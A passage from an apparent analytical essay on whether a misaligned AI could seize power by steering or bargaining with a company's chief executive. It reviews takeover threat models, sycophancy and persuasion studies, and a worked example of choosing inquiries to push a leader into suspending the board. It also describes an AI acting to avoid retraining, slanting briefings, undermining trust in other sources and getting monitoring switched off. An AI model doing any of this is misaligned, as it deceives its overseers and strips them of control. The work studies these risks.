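| Moderately capable AI, acting alone | 30% | 10 | 3 | 8 | −3.5 |
| Moderately capable AI, through a leader | 50% | 6 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Extremely capable AI, acting alone | 99% | 10 | 3 | 8 | 6.9 |
| Extremely capable AI, through a leader | 99% | 6 | 1 | 2 | 4.9 |

If staying within bounds is worth 1 to the AI, the moderately capable AI should work through the leader, and the extremely capable one should act alone. If it is worth 2, the moderately capable AI should stay within bounds. With these numbers, a leader is useful only to an AI that is too weak to win alone and not content with what it already has.

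### Acting without a leader

Much of the classic writing on AI risk describes the extremely capable AI in the table. Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) reconstructs the argument in that writing and finds that it relies heavily on the premise that some AIs will be able to take over the world very easily and by many different routes. Such an AI can ignore the consequences of failure because it will almost certainly succeed. If its training has given it a strong aversion to one route, it can look for another. It would have little reason to tolerate a chief executive's moods or to share anything it gained.

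Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible, though not obvious, that the first superintelligent AI would have this kind of advantage if progress is very fast. Many slightly weaker AIs would already have changed the world by then, partly by improving computer security and monitoring, and other companies' models would probably not be far behind. So there may be a period when a company's AI can influence the company's leaders but would probably lose an open fight.

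An AI in that position could wait until it was stronger, but its developers might retrain or replace it first. A leader who stops the retraining would remove that risk. Even an AI that could seize power alone might cultivate a leader. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out, in a different context, that a system able to do many things at once can pursue both the best and second-best means to its goal. An AI workforce with tens of thousands of agents fits that description.

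### The risk of exposure

A human partner might also reveal the plan, a risk the AI avoids by acting alone. The researcher Matthew Barnett, commenting on Carlsmith's 2024 essay, lists this among the ways a takeover could fail. Others might expose the plan too early, or catch the AI while it was trying to coordinate with people or other AIs.

Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how much the partner helps. Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of success alone and a 50% chance with a chief executive's help, if the chief executive keeps quiet. If the chief executive has a probability *e* of exposing the plan, the partnership gives the AI a (1 − *e*) × 50% chance of success. That is better than 30% only if *e* is below 40%. The AI could accept even less risk if discovery would lead the company to retrain it.

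This objection is much stronger against an alliance than against steering. To propose an alliance, the AI has to reveal something, and a leader who knows that it has aims of its own can report it. A leader who has read a year of slanted briefings knows of no plan to report. If that leader is hiding their own scheme from the board, they also have a personal reason to keep investigators away. But steering can leave evidence too, since a suspicious director could have someone compare the briefings with the underlying facts.

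### Lawful gains

Barnett's main argument is that even a selfish AI may do better without a takeover. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible, for example, could campaign for the right to own its labour, then sell its services and buy an enormous number of paperclips. A violent takeover would mean fighting everyone who stood to lose, including other AIs with different goals, and the AI could be shut down if it failed. Compromise and trade usually involve smaller losses than war. Barnett also expects that any future war of conquest would have humans and AIs on both sides, rather than all the AIs against all the humans.

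Barnett thinks the opposing argument proves too much. If living among powerful agents with different values were a good reason to take over violently, history should contain far more attempts than it does. For example, the rest of humanity has not violently disempowered Barnett, even though he doesn't share all his values with them.

Barnett applies this even to AIs that could win. He argues that as a takeover becomes easier, the benefits of attempting one, relative to compromise, may also shrink. An AI that could take over the world might still conclude that doing so would leave it with fewer paperclips than compromise would. In Carlsmith's terms, Barnett expects satisfaction to be high.

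Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, replied that a takeover can be dangerous even if it is peaceful and lawful. AIs might create an ideology so compelling that people willingly starve to support a growing robot economy. Or they might bribe politicians to legalise the heat pollution from robot factories, which then multiply across the sea floor and boil the oceans. Barnett considered the second case violent and unlawful because of the bribery, and Kokotajlo suggested replacing the bribes with legal lobbying. Barnett agreed that his argument did not address a peaceful takeover in which people voluntarily hand over control.

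Kokotajlo's examples are deliberately extreme, but the reply matters a great deal for AI companies. An AI working inside a company today can't sell its labour or own a data centre. It can lawfully gain something, such as more computing power or a promise not to retrain it, only if the company's leaders decide to give it. An AI that prefers lawful gains therefore still has a reason to influence those leaders, but it would have less reason to push them into a coup, which might fail and bring down the company that runs it.

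Companies could try to make good behaviour more attractive to an AI, for example by promising it a share of future resources if it cooperates. Another commenter on Carlsmith's essay was pessimistic about this, expecting that an AI whose values hardly overlap with ours would place almost no value on the options we consider harmless. Its plans would then tend to look benign while gradually strengthening its position. This is close to steering, so the two commenters disagree about whether a moderately capable AI would settle for what it is given.

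### The limits of persuasion

Perhaps an AI couldn't use a leader even if it tried. Chief executives regularly hear from lobbyists, investors and ambitious subordinates, and many are used to discounting what they hear. Getting a particular person to take a particular risk, especially one that could end in prison, is harder than shifting the average opinion of a large group. And as Harari notes, winning over one person achieves much less where others can overrule them.

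The best reply is that an AI can usually steer a leader by using motives the leader already has. The chief executive in the AI Futures Project's scenario already fears the government and likes control. His AI mainly tells him, correctly, that a plan is feasible. An AI adviser that wanted the same result for its own reasons would need to say very little that was false. It could also try over many months and with more than one executive, and drop any idea that met resistance before arousing suspicion.

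Honesty training might not prevent this. Carlsmith describes the worry, known as the "nearest unblocked neighbor", that if developers successfully train an AI not to do one thing, it may find something similar that its training doesn't rule out. An AI with a strong aversion to stating falsehoods could still choose which truths to put in a briefing. A later section covers experiments on persuasion, which give some idea of how much selecting truths this way can achieve.

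### Whether an AI would scheme at all

All of these arguments assume a misaligned AI that plans ahead and wants power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss two reasons to doubt this assumption. First, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues that extreme power has drawbacks and is usually no more useful for achieving a goal than moderate power, so an AI might do better to pursue its goal directly. Second, instead of an AI with one consistent goal, training may produce a bundle of habits that are each active only in some situations, much as people often act without thinking about their long-term aims.

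Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that extreme power would help with open-ended goals, such as "maximise pleasure", which have no limit in space or time. They think developers will have strong incentives to build AIs with such goals. An AI made of habits could still learn to plan, because planning is a flexible way to solve problems, and habits that gain resources might survive training because they work. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe their argument as credible rather than established, and think establishing it would take extensive empirical evidence.

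Carlsmith is more doubtful than they are that AIs will look far ahead. Most tasks companies want done are short, and he sees no strong commercial reason to build AIs that care about the indefinite future. But some tasks, such as helping a company grow over five years, require a longer view, and an adviser on corporate strategy is one of the systems most likely to need it.

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, reject the premise of a scheming superintelligence. Their original essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, predicts that AI will take decades to transform the economy and society. They consider "superintelligence", as people usually describe it, incoherent. In the future they describe, people and organisations stay in control, and controlling AI makes up a growing share of human work. They treat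 misalignment as one risk among several, along with accidents, arms races and misuse.

Narayanan and Kapoor most recently restated their view in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025). They stress that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable, and explain why they find it hard to identify a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*. They are expanding the argument into a book planned for 2027.

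If they are right, no company will soon have an AI workforce that can carry out a coup, and the people who control AI will have years to notice when its advice goes wrong. Their view is less reassuring about leaders, because a chief executive is one of the people in control, and the wrong one could misuse an obedient AI.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies directly, disputing, among other things, that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control is enough without alignment. The rapid rise in AI-led research at Anthropic now supports the AI Futures Project's view of how fast AI will spread. It is weak evidence of how quickly armies or ministries will adopt AI, but a plot that begins in an AI company depends first on adoption within that company.

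The evidence on control is more mixed. Control failed when OpenAI's agents compromised the company's research infrastructure, but people were still able to shut the system down. An incident like this also doesn't show that the agents were seeking power.

### The cruxes

Most of the disagreement comes down to four questions.

1. Can an AI steer experienced leaders into serious decisions that they would not otherwise have made? The case for steering needs only small pushes in a direction the leader already favours. Sceptics think that even these would usually fail when the stakes are high.
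2. Would a leader who knew that an AI had its own aims accept a bargain with it? The leader would need some reason to believe that the AI would keep its side after the seizure. The AI would need to trust the leader not to report the offer.
3. Would models try? A model might be misaligned in ways that have nothing to do with power, or want power but be content with what it can get lawfully. It might also be willing to help an ambitious leader without ever suggesting the idea.
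4. Would the checks hold? These include monitoring, audits for hidden goals, and boards that can overrule a chief executive. Much depends on whether the leader can switch them off.

A misaligned AI gains power through a leader only if it tries, the checks fail, and it manages to steer the leader or strike a bargain with them. A leader seizing power with the help of AI requires much less: the leader must want power, the AI must be willing to help, and the checks must fail. Good evidence that models don't scheme would therefore rule out the first danger but barely reduce the second, while strong checks would reduce both.

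The answers also depend on one another. Carlsmith distinguishes between relying on active safeguards to stop an AI from seizing power and relying on the AI not to want to. A leader whom an AI has won over can move a company from the first position to the second by turning off its monitoring. Anyone who multiplies the four chances as if they were independent will probably underestimate the danger.

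## Whether flattery changes a leader's judgement

Flattery is the simplest way an AI might steer a leader, and there is plenty of evidence about it because ordinary AI models already flatter their users. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate its user at the expense of accuracy. A sycophantic model might accept a user's wrong answer to a factual question or, less obviously, approve of something the user has done or plans to do.

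### How training produces flattery

Sycophancy can arise without any plan behind it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how developers use reinforcement learning to shape a model's answers after it has learned to predict text. The model writes responses to a prompt, and the developers score them with several reward signals and adjust the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Some signals reflect whether an answer is correct or safe, and others whether users like it. People often like answers that agree with them, so training on their approval can teach a model to agree.

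Training favours whichever answer scores higher overall, which depends on how much weight accuracy and approval each get. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 for accuracy and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If accuracy counts for 80% of the total, the candid answer scores 0.74 and the flattering one 0.66. If accuracy counts for only 60%, the candid answer scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72.

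OpenAI made a change of this kind in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy. The updated model endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

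Before the release, some expert testers felt the model was slightly off. But OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy, its standard tests looked good, and the users who tried the model liked it. OpenAI followed the users' feedback and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision. A chief executive who picks an AI adviser by how much they enjoy using it could make the same mistake.

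Years earlier, Perez and colleagues had found that larger models were more likely to repeat the answer a user preferred, and Sharma and colleagues had then studied five AI assistants for signs of deferring to users' views or copying their mistakes, according to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues traced such behaviour to training that rewards agreeable answers over correct ones. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which measures sycophancy at successive stages of training, disputes the usual explanation in its title.

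### How much current models flatter

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 AI models with human respondents and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often on average. One set of questions was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The community had judged all of the writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of the posts. Another set described harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work. Among answers that took a clear side, 47% endorsed the action.

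Those tests took place between March and August 2025, according to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) measured how often 17 models reversed their position on a topic. The rate ranged from 5.3% for Google's Gemini-3-Flash to 55.7% for Mistral-7B, a small open model. Among the 12 models scored on a public ranking of general ability, the more capable ones were less sycophantic.

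A low rate on this test doesn't rule out other kinds of flattery, because a model can keep to its position on a topic and still judge a user's plan too kindly. Flattery about plans matters more for a leader, since strategic questions rarely have answers that anyone can look up. Scores also depend on the details of the test. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* notes that a model's measured sycophancy can change substantially when the user asks a question instead of making an assertion.

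### Telling flattery from scheming

A misaligned AI seeking a leader's trust would have good reason to flatter them, and its flattery could be identical to an ordinary model's. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* defines a model's sycophancy by its output alone, whereas calling a person sycophantic usually implies that they are insincere. The paper's test compares a model's answers to the same question with and without a wrong opinion from the user, and counts how often the answer changes to match the opinion. The resulting score can't distinguish a model that agrees out of habit from one that agrees as part of a plan.

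An ordinary sycophantic model agrees with whatever the user favours, but a misaligned adviser might praise some ideas more than others because it would gain more from encouraging them. Investigators could check for this by telling the adviser in one test that the chief executive favours stricter monitoring of AI agents, and in another that the chief executive favours looser monitoring. Much warmer praise for looser monitoring would be a warning sign. But an AI capable of scheming might recognise the test and praise both equally. Even if investigators noticed a difference, they might attribute it to sycophancy because they already expect to find that flaw.

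A misaligned AI might also not need to plan its flattery. If training has made it agreeable, that habit will earn it a good deal of trust, and it can limit its scheming to the few pieces of advice that affect its own position.

### What flattery does to people's judgement

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments on the effects of flattery, with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified.

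People who received the flattering reply rated themselves as more in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and by 25% in the real ones. They were less willing to apologise or make amends, by 28% and 21% in the imagined disputes and by 10% in the real ones. They also trusted the flattering AI more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

In one of the experiments, some participants were told that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Participants trusted the supposed AI less, but its flattery had just as much effect on how right they felt. Flattery had a stronger effect on participants who thought their adviser was objective, and many executives may see an AI as objective because it has no career to advance.

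The effects were smallest in the real disputes, so they may be even smaller when a leader has a lot at stake. The experiments also compared the flattering adviser with one that told people they were in the wrong, not with a neutral one, so some of the difference may have come from the criticism.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) included a neutral comparison. Across three experiments, 3,285 people talked briefly to a chatbot, usually about a political issue such as gun control or immigration. In the first experiment, described in Hedrih's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (2026), one group had a chatbot that validated their views, a second had one that challenged them, and a third used GPT-4o without special instructions. A control group chatted about cats and dogs instead.

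*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that a chatbot that validated people's views made their attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. These changes are small, but they came from one short conversation. GPT-4o without special instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme.

Flattered participants also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence. They tended to see the validating chatbot as unbiased and the challenging one as highly biased. A leader who reacted the same way might dismiss the more honest of two advisers as biased.

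To separate the effects of validation and evidence, the third experiment had some chatbots supply facts and others only agree or disagree. The one-sided facts made people's attitudes more extreme, while the validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable.

Batista and Griffiths found something similar in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), using a question that had a right answer. They asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was "even numbers", but many people guess something narrower, such as "numbers that go up by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated their guess, rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and received another sequence from a chatbot running GPT-5.1. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose the sequence.

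| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list that fitted the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Without instructions, the model had about the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. Every sequence it was supposed to show fitted the true rule, so a participant could become surer of a wrong guess without hearing anything false. However, the task was an abstract puzzle that took most people about five minutes and paid $1.10. Executives deciding the future of a company would have more reason to check their guesses.

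There is less evidence about longer use. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying Over Time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues) reports on five studies with 3,075 people, one of which lasted three weeks. The studies found that sycophantic AI changes how people approach their closest relationships. If it has a similar effect at work, a leader could come to prefer the AI to colleagues who argue back.

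### How agreement can feed a false belief

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) tests whether flattery misleads only careless thinkers, using a mathematical model of a user who reasons perfectly from the evidence they receive. The user might be a chief executive who wonders whether the board is plotting against them, when it isn't. Each round of the conversation has four steps.

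1. The user states an opinion, chosen in proportion to their current belief. Someone who is 70% sure of a plot will say there is one 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot looks at two facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. With probability π, the chatbot gives whichever response best supports the opinion the user has just stated. Otherwise it reports one of the facts at random.
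4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

The chatbot has no goal of convincing the user of anything. It only agrees with the latest statement.

Each fact the user hears multiplies their odds of a plot by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, if it points towards a plot, and divides them by 1.5 if it points away. A user who starts at even odds becomes 99% sure of the plot after hearing 12 more facts for it than against it, since 1.5¹² is about 130. An impartial chatbot rarely produces that large a surplus, because only 40% of the facts point towards a plot.

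A sycophantic chatbot can strengthen a user's false belief without lying. Suppose the user wrongly believes there is a plot, and the chatbot chooses which of two facts to report. If each fact has a 40% chance of supporting the belief, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. The facts that reach the user then favour the false belief by nearly two to one. With five facts to choose from, the chance rises to 92%. A company produces far more than five facts a day, so an AI that writes a briefing will nearly always find something to support the reader's suspicion.

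Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each rate of flattery they tested. When the chatbot always flattered and could make facts up, half the simulated users became at least 99% sure of a false belief. When it could only state true facts, fewer users became that sure, but some still did.

Warning the users also helped only partly. Warned users could work out how sycophantic their chatbot was, and they quickly learned to ignore one that flattered them most of the time. But a chatbot that flattered them in 10% to 50% of its responses still misled them more often than an impartial one did. Selected truths misled warned users more than invented facts did, probably because selected truths are harder to recognise as flattery.

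The user in this model has no other source of information, but a chief executive also has lawyers, colleagues and financial results to learn from. The model therefore best fits a leader who gets most of their information through one AI system. It also explains how suspicion could grow even if nobody intends it. *Technological folie à deux* illustrates this with simulated conversations in which a user starts by wondering why their team left them out of lunch. The user's paranoia and the chatbot's replies then reinforce each other.

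### Flattered chief executives

Few of the people in these experiments were leaders, but management researchers have studied the flattery that chief executives receive from human colleagues. Park, Westphal and Stern (2011), in *Set up for a Fall*, surveyed chief executives, other senior managers and directors of US companies between 2001 and 2007. They proposed that high-status chief executives attract more flattery because their favour is worth more. Flattery then makes them overconfident (they rate their own judgement and leadership more highly than their peers do), so they are less likely to change a failing strategy.

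The data confirmed these predictions. Further analysis suggested that failing to change could prolong a company's poor performance and eventually lead to the chief executive's dismissal. According to *Mirror, mirror* (Henretty, 2012), the chance of dismissal rose by up to 64% for heavily flattered chief executives of underperforming companies.

A little flattery is apparently enough to change a leader's judgement. Colleagues admitted to an average of 3.64 slightly exaggerated compliments about the chief executive's strategic insight over 12 months, according to Social Science Space, a website about social research. They may have given more than they admitted to. Even so, an AI adviser could easily give that many compliments in a morning, though a leader may value praise from a fellow executive more.

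Flattery also benefits the flatterer. Park and colleagues cite earlier work by two of them, which found that managers and directors who flattered a chief executive were much more likely to get that person's recommendation for a seat on another company's board. A grateful leader could similarly give an AI system access to more data or computing power.

The study relied on surveys, so it can't rule out other explanations as well as an experiment could. For example, stubborn chief executives might attract flatterers. The main effect was also that leaders kept doing what they were already doing, which is far less drastic than overthrowing a board. The two could still be connected, because a flattered chief executive whose strategy is failing may soon face dismissal and would then have a strong personal reason to want the board removed.

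*Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025), a Harvard Business Review article, describes an experiment in which nearly 300 executives and managers forecast Nvidia's share price a month ahead. Participants first saw a chart of recent prices, and the researchers had picked Nvidia because its shares had risen so much, according to *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025). After making a forecast, half the participants could ask ChatGPT questions and half could talk to their peers.

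The executives who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and confident, and their forecasts got worse. Those who talked to peers became more cautious and more accurate. Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest that the detail and authoritative tone of ChatGPT's answers made the executives overconfident.

The result on accuracy is weak evidence, because it depends on how one company's shares happened to perform. If Nvidia had done better, the optimists might have looked like the better forecasters. The rise in confidence doesn't depend on the share price, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of flattery. ChatGPT may simply have given executives more material to support an optimistic view.

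### From overconfidence to a seizure of power

The participants in these studies became surer of themselves, less willing to apologise or slower to change course, but none took a step towards seizing power illegally. To contribute to a coup, flattery would have to affect a decision that could put the leader in prison.

It might do so if the leader was already close to acting. Suppose a chief executive is considering a move against the board, and let *G* be what they would gain from success and *L* what they would lose from failure. If they think the chance of success is *p*, the gamble looks worthwhile when

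*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

If failure would be four times as bad as success would be good, a leader needs to be more than 80% sure of success to go ahead. A leader who is 77% sure will hold back, but four extra percentage points of confidence would change their mind. The same four points would make no difference to a leader who was 20% sure.

Flattery could therefore have a large effect on a few people even if its average effect is small. A leader might also talk to an AI every day for years, while most of the experiments involved a single conversation. Power and narcissism may make some leaders especially receptive to flattery. The AI could also encourage a leader's belief that they are in the right, which might matter more than the odds of success to someone who sees a power grab as self-defence. A leader who has dismissed one objection with the AI's approval may find it easier to dismiss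 the next, more serious one.

A weakness of this argument is that ordinary flattery reinforces whatever a leader is already inclined to do, whether bold or cautious. Most leaders presumably start out firmly opposed to staging a coup, so a sycophantic model would strengthen that opposition. Even a leader who wanted to go ahead would need help from other people, who might see what was happening. In research with 4,612 participants, *Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2023) found that leaders who do favours for flatterers often look naive to observers.

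This objection seems right about ordinary sycophancy, which could strengthen an existing wish to seize power but would rarely create one. A misaligned AI could steer a leader towards that wish by praising their bolder ideas and responding coolly to the cautious ones. None of these experiments tested an adviser that did this over months, let alone with a chief executive. Praise may also be the less important part of the method. In Rathje and colleagues' third experiment, one-sided facts rather than praise changed people's attitudes, so an adviser that never complimented a leader might still influence them by choosing what to report.

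## Whether an adviser can steer a leader by choosing the evidence or inventing a crisis

An adviser can mislead a leader without flattery or false statements by giving selective advice, choosing what to include, leave out or emphasise. An adviser can also manufacture a crisis by inventing, provoking or exaggerating a threat so that drastic action looks necessary. A misaligned AI inside a company could do both, because it may help decide what the company investigates and write what its leaders read about the results.

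### Choosing what to investigate

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how far an adviser can influence a perfectly rational person just by choosing which inquiries to run. In its example, a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but must report whatever they reveal. The example's numbers can also describe a chief executive with an AI adviser.

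Suppose a chief executive thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival on the board is about to seize control of the company. If that estimate rises to 50%, the chief executive will force the rival out and suspend the board. The adviser wants this whether or not there is a plot.

Without an inquiry, the chief executive does nothing. A perfectly accurate inquiry would make them act 30% of the time, whenever there really was a plot. The adviser can do better with an inquiry that is too sensitive, such as a search of the rival's messages for complaints about the chief executive. Suppose this search always finds something if the rival is plotting, but also finds something in three-sevenths of cases (about 43%) where the rival is innocent. Out of 100 companies in this position:

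- 30 have a real plot, and the search raises the alarm in all 30
- 70 have no plot, and the search raises a false alarm in 30 of them and finds nothing in the other 40.

Half of the 60 alarms coincide with a real plot, so a chief executive who hears one is 50% sure there is a plot, and acts. The adviser has therefore made the chief executive act 60% of the time using only true reports.

No inquiry can raise the chance of action above 60%. A rational person can't expect an inquiry to change their suspicion on average, because they would then have a reason to change it already. The chief executive's beliefs after the inquiry must therefore average 30%. If they act with probability *A*, and are at least 50% sure each time, those cases contribute at least 0.5 × *A* to the average. Since 0.5 × *A* can't exceed 0.3, *A* can't exceed 0.6. More generally, the highest chance of action is the starting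 belief divided by the belief needed for action.

The chief executive gains nothing from the search. They make the right decision in 70 of the 100 companies: the 30 with real plots and the 40 where the search finds nothing. They would also have been right in 70 if they had never investigated or acted.

### What the 60% figure assumes

The adviser has to commit to an inquiry in advance and report the result truthfully, and the chief executive has to know how the inquiry works. Kamenica and Gentzkow think this is realistic when the law requires disclosure, or when people can see which tests someone has ordered and verify the results. An AI adviser might meet these conditions if it had to propose each investigation in writing and human staff saw the raw findings.

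Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that if the chief executive reasons correctly, the adviser can't gain more by relaxing the commitment or by communicating in any other way.

But a real chief executive may underestimate how often the inquiry accuses innocent people. Suppose they think the rate is 10% when it is actually 43%. They will expect 7 false alarms for every 30 correct ones, so an alarm will make them 81% sure of a plot that is only 50% likely. Even a cautious leader who insists on being 80% sure would then act. An adviser could cause a similar mistake by running several inquiries and mentioning only the ones that found something.

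The adviser might also write some of the alarms itself. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies cases where an interested party sometimes controls a report and the reader can't tell when. In the example, suppose the chief executive knows that the adviser takes over the report more than three-sevenths of the time and always raises the alarm when it does. False alarms would outnumber real ones, so the chief executive should ignore every alarm. An adviser that writes its own alarms therefore relies on the leader not suspecting how often it does this.

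Most executives would also need to be more than 50% sure before doing something that could put them in prison. If a chief executive starts with a 5% suspicion and needs to be 90% sure, even the inquiry best suited to the adviser's aim would lead them to act less than 6% of the time. Choosing inquiries is therefore a weak way to steer a leader who trusts their colleagues, though it works much better on one who is already suspicious. An AI might have to spend months making a leader suspicious before it could get them to act by choosing the right inquiry.

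Real situations are also much less tidy than the model. The economist Karthik Tadepalli, whose essay *Bayesian Persuasion* applies the model to persuasive AI, expects that defining all the possible states of the world would usually be impossible in practice. A chief executive may be asking a question as vague as whether the board can be trusted. Nobody could measure the adviser's influence over that question exactly, but its vagueness gives the adviser more freedom to decide what counts as evidence.

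### Experiments on AI advisers with hidden aims

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI with a hidden aim could lead people to worse choices. Its 233 participants considered either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a friend. Each case had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, spent at least ten turns discussing them with a GPT-4o assistant, and rated them again.

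One version of the assistant tried to help. A second had a secret instruction to promote one of the harmful options, and a third had the same instruction plus a list of psychological tactics. In the purchasing problems, people moved to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the second assistant and 59.6% with the third, compared with 28.3% with the helpful one. (The paper's abstract instead gives 62.3% for the second assistant and 35.8% for the helpful one.) In the emotional problems, the rates were 42.3% with the second assistant, 41.5% with the third and 12.8% with the helpful one.

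The tactics therefore made no real difference to people's choices, but they may have made the purchasing assistant's hidden aim easier to detect. About 29% of people whose assistant had the tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% of those whose assistant had only the hidden aim. Most people in both groups still found the assistant helpful.

These assistants were free to lie, and sometimes did. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, included a more honest adviser. In the study, 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. One group read cards that favoured one side. Another talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of promoting one side but was told not to deceive people or invent facts. A third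 group talked to a model that was explicitly told to manipulate them.

The table gives the share of people who switched sides, among those who initially opposed what the cards or the model promoted.

| Topic | One-sided cards | AI with a hidden goal, told not to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | 35% | 62% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% |
| Health supplement | 46% | 41% |

On investments, the model explicitly told to manipulate people changed 65% of their minds, not significantly more than the model told not to deceive. Manipulation did help on health, where the cards were unusually persuasive and people found the AI repetitive and less knowledgeable.

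The AI changed people's stated views more readily than it changed what they did with their money. In the investment study, participants could keep a bonus of about a dollar or stake it on the strategy they had chosen. About 60% of those who had talked to the model that was told not to deceive staked the bonus, compared with 52% of those who had read the cards. On policy and health, the AI had no significant effect on whether people gave up money.

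Akbulut and colleagues also found that, in the policy conversations, people changed their minds less when they met appeals to fear, and more when they met attempts to make them doubt those around them or institutions such as the news media. These are only correlations, but they suggest that an AI trying to invent a crisis might do better to undermine a leader's trust in other sources than to sound frightening.

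### Large numbers of facts

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues studied what makes an AI persuasive. In their experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models, which openly argued for a position. The researchers gave the models different strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to moral values or supplying facts and evidence.

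Models told to supply facts were the most persuasive, moving opinions by 10.6 percentage points on average, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. About 40% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

However, the claims were often wrong. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use information, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. The errors don't seem to have caused the persuasion, because when the researchers told another model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. An adviser with many true facts may therefore have little need to invent claims.

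### Whether executives would resist

None of these three studies tested executives deciding the future of their company. Executives have more reason to check what they hear, and they have staff to do it. That should protect them fairly well against false claims, which made up about 30% of the claims from the most persuasive combinations in Hackenburg and colleagues' data. It protects them less well against selective advice, because a fact-checker can confirm every sentence in a briefing without learning what it left out.

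High stakes probably also make leaders harder to steer. If people become more cautious when they might lose a dollar, a leader who might lose their freedom should be even more cautious. But the political conversations lasted only nine minutes on average, and an adviser could have much longer to persuade a leader. AI advice can also mislead executives. Those who consulted ChatGPT about Nvidia's share price became more confident and less accurate.

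The size of the effect is hard to predict in a new setting. The same model was far more effective on investments than on health, and results in India differed from those in Britain and the United States. The 62% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how many chief executives would change their minds about their boards. Still, it seems safe to conclude that an AI doesn't need special psychological skill to mislead people who think it is trying to help them.

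### A staged attack: Mukden, 1931

In a crisis, leaders have less time to check evidence, and the people who bring them the evidence may have created the crisis. On the night of 18 September 1931, officers of Japan's Kwantung Army, which guarded a Japanese-owned railway in north-eastern China, set off a small explosion beside the track near Mukden (now Shenyang). The army blamed Chinese soldiers and attacked their barracks that same night.

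The plotters also controlled the reports. The main planners, Itagaki Seishirō and Ishiwara Kanji, were on the staff of the army's commander, Honjō Shigeru, who had arrived only weeks before and apparently knew nothing of the plot. His officers told him that the Chinese had attacked and urged him to strike back, and he agreed after hesitating.

Japanese diplomats in Mukden could have investigated the explosion. They soon suspected the army, and the consul-general reported their suspicions to Tokyo. But the army controlled the site, and an officer drew a sword when a consular official argued for negotiations on the night of the explosion.

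The army pressured the government in Tokyo as well as deceiving it. The cabinet decided to stop the fighting from spreading, but the army kept advancing, and Japanese troops in Korea crossed the border without authorisation. Within days, ministers had to choose between approving an operation already under way and disowning soldiers in the field, and they approved the spending.

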